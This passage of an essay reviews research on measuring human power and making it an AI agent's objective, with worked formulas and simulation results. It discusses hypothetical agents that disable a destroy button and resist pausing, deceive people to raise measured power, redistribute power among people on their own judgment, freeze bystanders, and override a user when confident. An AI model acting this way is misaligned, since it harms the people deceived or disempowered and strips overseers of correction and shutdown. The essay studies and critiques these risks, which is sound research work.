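The traveller with the mystery tickets has 1 bit of empowerment because her destination always reveals which ticket she chose. But even with the right ticket, she has only a 1/2 probability of reaching any particular city, so each of the four cities contributes 1/4 to the sum. With ζ = 1, each would contribute 1/2 and she would have 1 bit on both measures.

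Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Full control over four outcomes gives 2 bits, and leaving all four to chance gives −2. Oddly, this value gives the traveller with the mystery tickets the same power as someone whom others send to one fixed destination. She has some influence and that person has none, but she also faces more uncertainty, and the measure combines the two in a single number.

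### How more options can reduce power

Giving a person more options always increases their empowerment if each option has a different result, because the calculation assumes that the person could use every option perfectly. But people make more mistakes when they have more options, so extra options can reduce their power in Heitzig and Potham's measure.

Suppose a woman is ten times as likely to choose the option she wants as any other particular option. With k options, her chance of getting what she wants is 10/(k + 9), and with ζ = 2 her power is

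I = log₂[k × (10/(k + 9))²]

| Number of options | Chance of choosing the right one | Goal attainment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.73 bits | 1 bit |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 50 | 17% | 0.52 bits | 5.64 bits |
| 100 | 9% | −0.25 bits | 6.64 bits |

Her power is highest with nine options. A more careful person would do best with a longer menu.

Real people don't always choose like this. A library with a million books doesn't overwhelm a reader who can search the catalogue, and headings make a menu of 100 dishes easier to use. Applying the measure would require evidence about how people use particular menus, tools and institutions. If the model overestimates people's abilities, it will count options they can't use, and if it underestimates them, taking options away will look harmless.

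### Control that serves no goal

The measures can also disagree about people who choose perfectly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can give her access either to the goals or to a board with seven switches unrelated to them.

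With the board, she can flip any switch or do nothing at each step. That makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but she can't attain any of her goals. With access to the goals, she can reach one of them at any of the three steps or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the board. A robot that maximised goal attainment would give her access to the goals, since she could then attain any of the four, which gives 2 bits.

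Rewiring causes another problem. If a lift is rewired so that every button takes people to the wrong floor, its riders have as much empowerment as before, because different buttons still lead to different floors. But as long as they keep pressing the usual buttons, they never reach the floor they want, so their capability for every floor is zero. Their capability would recover once they learned the new layout, if the model of their behaviour included learning.

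To see how much the measures differ without such traps, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, where every outcome was a possible goal. They set ζ to 1 and assumed perfectly rational choices. They reported a rank correlation of 0.58 between empowerment and goal attainment, which means the two measures put roughly four out of five pairs of situations in the same order. The measures are clearly related, but even in these favourable conditions one couldn't safely replace the other.

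Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor a system that people already use. If outcomes reveal nothing about what users wanted, then what they wanted made no difference. The amount that outcomes do reveal is at least

P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

where P is how often users attain the goal they are pursuing, and q is how often an outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random. With ten possible goals and one satisfied per interaction on average, q is 0.1. If P fell from 0.8 to 0.4, this minimum would fall from about 1.97 bits to 0.45, which could be an early sign of disempowerment.

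The formula can mislead unless one also checks that P is higher than q. A system that never gave users what they wanted would still score 0.15 bits, because one could infer from its outcomes what they had *not* wanted. One also needs to know what each user was trying to do, which the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* often didn't show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using the result to train the system, because that would corrupt the measurement.

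### The choice of goals and states

Counting goals requires a list of them, and different lists can give very different answers. Suppose a man can see a doctor and eat pasta, and each counts as one goal. If he loses access to the doctor, his power falls from 1 bit to 0. Now suppose the list has a separate goal for each of 100 pasta shapes. Losing the doctor then reduces his power by about 0.014 bits, from log₂ 101 to log₂ 100.

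Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But someone still has to decide what counts as a separate state, and a model that describes pasta in more detail than health will give much the same result. They had objected in their 2025 paper that single final states would be too specific as goals in complex settings and would work badly if someone made the model more detailed. They also warn that an AI could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and its goals, and call for independent attempts to find such faults. Empowerment has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which differences between outcomes count.

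A related objection is that the measure counts all goals equally. Being able to choose any of sixteen ringtones gives 4 bits, while being able to stay in a violent home or leave it gives 1. Heitzig and Potham treat goals equally to avoid guessing which ones a person has. They add that one could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update the weights as the AI learns about her. Ringtones would then count for less if she never changes hers, but the risk of guessing wrongly would return. Weighting by likelihood could also undervalue goals that are rare but important. Most people seldom need emergency surgery, but being unable to get it would be a serious loss of power.

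### Dependence, power over others and changed wants

C includes whatever help the AI is expected to give. Someone who can attain sixteen goals with an assistant and two without it has 4 bits of power as long as the assistant keeps helping. She has much less by Oberman's standard, which counts only what she can secure regardless of what the assistant does. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI's calculations could include a small chance that it breaks down or turns against people. Her measured power would then depend partly on how well she could manage alone.

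The measure also doesn't distinguish power over people from other abilities. If a manager can get a report written, C is the same whether he writes it himself, uses a machine or threatens an employee. Dahl's formula would show the threat as power over the employee, but I doesn't represent it separately. Heitzig and Potham say they didn't investigate people's ability to influence what others can attain, and recommend studying it with both game theory and evidence about real behaviour. They also mention that one could measure a group's power by the goals its members could attain together. That would include the power of workers who can stop a factory only if they all strike.

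Changes in what people want are harder to include. Suppose a chatbot gradually persuades a woman that she doesn't want to leave her town. If she could still leave as easily as before, her capability for that goal stays the same, because C measures how well she would do *if* she wanted to go. Her score therefore doesn't reflect Lukes's third dimension of power, shaping what people want. Counting possible goals has the advantage that nobody can raise her score just by teaching her to want only what she can already have. But it also means the score doesn't register any loss when someone else has decided which of her options she will ever want to use.

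## Making human power the objective of an AI agent

Developers could use a measure of human power to detect disempowerment, but they could also make it an AI agent's objective. The agent would then try to protect and increase what people are able to do. This proposal draws on instrumental convergence. If power is useful for almost any goal, an agent that gives people power should be helpful whatever their goals are, without having to guess what they want.

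### Helping one person

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes a version of this for a robot and a human partner. The laws in Isaac Asimov's stories tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, but a robot can only follow them if it understands words like "harm". Salge and Polani wanted to pursue similar aims without relying on language, so they used empowerment, the channel capacity between actions and their consequences.

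A robot that maintains a person's empowerment has a reason to keep her alive and uninjured, because injury reduces what she can do. A robot that maintains its own empowerment has a reason to keep itself working. Obedience is scored by how much the person's actions influence the robot, so a robot that ignores her scores zero. But a robot that reliably did the opposite of what she asked would score as well as an obedient one.

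Salge and Polani offered proof-of-principle scenarios and presented empowerment as a heuristic. Their robot had only one person to help, so it didn't have to choose between people.

### When helping one person disempowers another

A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, which gives the manager more options and everyone else fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied such effects in a simulation with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a 5-by-5 grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and get a new goal when they reach it. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

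Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind received any reward for helping the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random, and counted any loss as disempowerment. They tested 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities:

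| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, when it increases the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistants expected the bystander to move at random and planned around that.

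These rates depend on the choice of baseline, here a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts stuck in a corner and the assistant never moves the box that would free it. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident. A random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander now and then, which lowers the standard in the last row and may explain part of the drop to 27 per cent. The lower standard also makes the 96 per cent more striking.

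Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment above the baseline in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A plain sum also has a flaw that this test wasn't designed to detect, which is that it counts 4 bits for one person and none for the other as equal to 2 bits each.

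### Adding up the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham designed an objective that avoids this flaw. They start from I, their measure of how many goals a person can reliably attain, and combine everyone's power at a given moment into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers all the people and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people who have 4 bits between them could score as follows:

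| Power of each person | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625 | −0.09 |

The formula for P follows from axioms, as the measure of individual power does. Under these axioms, for example, everyone counts in the same way, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, and adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged.

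Heitzig and Potham especially wanted to protect a person's last choice. With ξ = 1, if someone falls from 1 bit to 0, her term in the sum rises from 0.5 to 1. Another person with 1 bit contributes only 0.5, so no gain to that person, however large, can make up for her loss. But the protection weakens as the number of people grows. If a million others have 1 bit each, a gain of about 0.0000015 bits for each of them would outweigh her loss. To rule this out, ξ would have to be about 20, and the agent would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

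Another difficulty is that adding people can lower P. One person with 2 bits gives a P of 2, but two such people give a P of 1. An agent that could influence how many children people have might therefore prefer that they have fewer. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people in their model, and warn that problems of population ethics are likely to arise when an agent works on a very large scale.

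### Time, uncertainty and soft maximisation

The agent also has to weigh power now against power later, and certain power against uncertain power. Heitzig and Potham define long-term human power as

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ · 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The sum covers the present and all future moments, t is the number of steps from now, γ is the agent's discount factor and E is the average over possible futures. The parameter η (eta) makes the agent prefer steady power to power that rises and falls, and ρ (rho) makes it dislike uncertainty. If only one moment matters and η and ρ are both 1, a P that is certain to be 2 is worth 2, while an even chance of 3 or 1 is worth 1.68.

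The agent chooses its action at random instead of always taking the one with the highest L. Each action's probability is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power that the agent expects after that action. With β = 5, an action whose Q is 1 bit higher than another's is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham chose this *soft* maximisation because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and an agent that pushed the measure as high as possible might sacrifice those aspects completely.

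A low β is also dangerous when there are many bad actions. With β = 1, an action that is 5 bits worse than the best one is only 1/32 as likely, but if there are a thousand such actions, the agent will choose one of them about 31 times as often as the best one. A high β offers little protection if a harmful action looks much better than everything else. Softness reduces the damage from small errors in the measure more than from large ones.

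### How the agent could be useful without knowing anyone's goals

Heitzig and Potham proved several results about how such an agent would behave in very simple models. One is that the agent would offer a person about the number of options that gives her the most power, which was nine in the earlier example, rather than as many as possible.

Another result concerns confirmation. Suppose a woman wants the agent to do either A or B, but she gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The agent decides in advance how many times she must give the same order before it obeys. If her answers conflict, the process starts again. Each answer takes one step, and her discount factor is 0.99. Her capability for the action she wants is then

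| Orders needed in all | Capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

The agent therefore asks for confirmation once, which makes two orders in all. A third order would prevent a few more mistakes, but the harm from the delay would outweigh that benefit. By the same formula, the agent would require three orders if her error rate were 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, her answers are no better than coin tosses, so the agent would obey the first order.

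The agent also has a reason to make binding promises. Suppose a household robot has two unlabelled buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. A person who has to guess gets the drink she wants half the time, which, with ζ = 2, gives her −1 bit of power over her drinks. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following them, she has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham proved that committing is never worse than not committing, and usually better, if the person is perfectly rational and doesn't care about the commitment itself. If there are many possible goals and few buttons, the agent could group similar goals and give each group a button.

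An agent that doesn't know in advance what people want can still be useful if it arranges for people to tell it and then does as they say.

### Pause and destroy buttons

An agent that values human power has a reason to keep working, since people can do less without its help. Heitzig and Potham modelled an agent that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each enabled button gives the person an extra bit of power, because she might want the agent to be paused or destroyed. But she loses the agent's help temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it.

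They concluded that the agent will usually disable the destroy button, and that it will usually enable the pause button unless it expects her to pause it too often or its help is worth too much. Their approximate condition for enabling the pause button is γpd < 1, where p is the chance that she has it paused at any step and d is the number of bits its help is worth.

The proof appears to contain a slip, however. It represents a power of y bits by y^(−ξη), but the definition of L requires 2^(−ξηy). With that expression and ξη = 1, the condition becomes

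γp(2^d − 1) < 1

For γ = 0.99, the two versions compare as follows:

| What the agent's help is worth | Enables the pause button if p is below (published condition) | Enables it if p is below (condition from the definition of L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | any value | any value |
| 3 bits | 34% | 14% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% |

With 10 bits of help, a person can attain about a thousand times as many goals as she could alone. An AI system that gives this much help would let her pause it only if it expected her to do so at most about once in a thousand steps. In both versions, the agent resists more as people rely on it more, which is also when it would be hardest to replace.

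The agent enables the pause button only because pausing it is one of the things the human might want to do, not because she might have noticed a fault that it missed. If its model of the world is wrong, it will overestimate the value of its help and so resist being paused.

### What is still conjecture

Heitzig and Potham make other predictions about the agent without proof. They expect it to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and to withhold the means of self-harm unless it thinks the person will probably not use them. They also expect it to split resources equally in most cases, except when a resource is useless in small amounts. For example, if two patients need an operation and there is only enough money for one, the agent would do better to give all of it to one patient.

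The experimental evidence is slight. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained an agent in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The agent didn't know which square she wanted to reach, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The result shows that the objective can produce a helpful sequence of steps without a separate reward for each one. But the experiment had no pause button, and with only one person, it couldn't test how the agent divides power between people.

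Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating the measure in larger settings and testing the approach, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet. They also call for tests with real people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, later compared empowerment and goal attainment. They explicitly don't claim that any of the quantities they study is a safe objective on its own. They mention another manuscript on how an agent that maximises goal attainment could manipulate which goals count.

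### Deceiving people for the sake of their power

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their agent might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose two neighbours would each help clear a shared road only if they expected the other to help. The agent could falsely tell each of them that the other had already agreed. Both would then help, and the cleared road would let them attain more of their goals. The measure of power would increase even though the agent had deceived them.

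As a remedy, they suggest penalising the agent for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the agent predicts. In the example, though, once both neighbours believe the lie, each is right to expect the other's help, so there may be little gap to penalise. The penalty also wouldn't cover lies about other subjects, such as the agent's own plans.

### Who manages the balance of power

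Heitzig and Potham's objective, L, includes only human power, although they present it as a way to manage the balance of power between humans and AI agents. Suppose one AI system gives everyone an extra bit of power and gains none itself, while another does the same and becomes a thousand times more powerful. Both get the same score, so L by itself gives an agent no reason to avoid gaining more power than it gives people.

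The agent might have such a reason if developers made it assume a small chance that it would turn against people, as Heitzig and Potham suggest. It might then teach people to manage without it, avoid gaining abilities that a corrupt version could misuse, and perhaps leave the destroy button working. How far it went would depend on the chance that developers told it to assume.

The agent would also decide how much power each person has. Suppose one person has 10 bits of power and can attain about a thousand goals, while another has 1 bit and can attain two. With ξ = 1, the agent would reduce the first person to 3 bits, or eight goals, if this raised the second to 2 bits, or four goals, because P would rise from about 1 to 1.4. Some people would call this fair and others tyranny. In a democracy they could argue about it and vote, but here whether the agent makes the trade depends on the value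 of ξ.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that effects like redistribution or resisting shutdown are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. But this defence assumes the measure of human power is right, and someone who wanted to pause the agent might doubt that. As it stands, the proposal leaves the AI to manage the balance of power. People could influence that balance only to the extent that letting them do so served the agent's measure.

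### Limiting the agent's own power instead

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2020, limits the agent directly. The agent has an ordinary task, but it pays a penalty for changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals. In simplified form, it maximises

task reward − λ · average |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at the i-th of these other goals after the action, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery if it first takes a key to every gate on the estate, and 8 if it goes the long way round. If taking the key changes its other abilities by 6 on average, the long way changes them by 1, and λ is 1, the robot scores 4 with the key and 7 without it. It therefore leaves the key alone.

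Penalising an agent for every gain in power addresses the gap in Heitzig and Potham's objective, because it gives the agent a reason not to gain more than its task requires. It also doesn't need a model of human behaviour. But because the penalty depends on the agent's own abilities, it can overlook harm to people. For example, freezing a bystander for three steps might barely change what an assistant can do, so the penalty would be small. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that measures that check only which states remain reachable can miss a person's loss of influence over a state that others can still bring about. The penalty also doesn't affect whether the task itself is good.

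### Learning what people want

In an *assistance game*, the agent tries to satisfy a person's actual goals, but it starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from her behaviour. This uncertainty can give it a reason to accept correction. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. If she can stop the plan whenever it is bad, the expected value rises to 6, so the agent should let her stop it. Here, unlike in the model with the pause button, the agent defers to her because she may know something it doesn't.

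The agent has less reason to let her decide as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good and thinks she makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, going ahead is worth 9.8 and letting her decide only about 9.4. An agent that had confidently learned the wrong goal would therefore override her.

Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games assume a person has true goals that the agent can identify from what she does. This can be hard, for example when someone buys cigarettes every day while trying to quit. The agent may also influence people in order to learn their goals, and if it does, it already has some power over them in Dahl's sense. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that influenced simulated people and identified their goals sooner than other methods did. Identifying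 goals sooner matters because a task that takes 18.7 steps on average with correct help could take twice as long if the robot did everything wrong.

The approaches can be combined. Heitzig and Potham suggest an agent that learns what its user wants and helps with it, but takes only actions that it expects to keep aggregate human power from falling in the long run. Such an agent would have less reason to redistribute power, because it would only have to maintain human power, not increase it. It would still need the same measure of human power, with the same difficulties about which goals and people to count. The requirement could also be impossible to meet. In an epidemic, for example, every available action might leave people with less power, and developers would have to decide in advance what the agent should do then.
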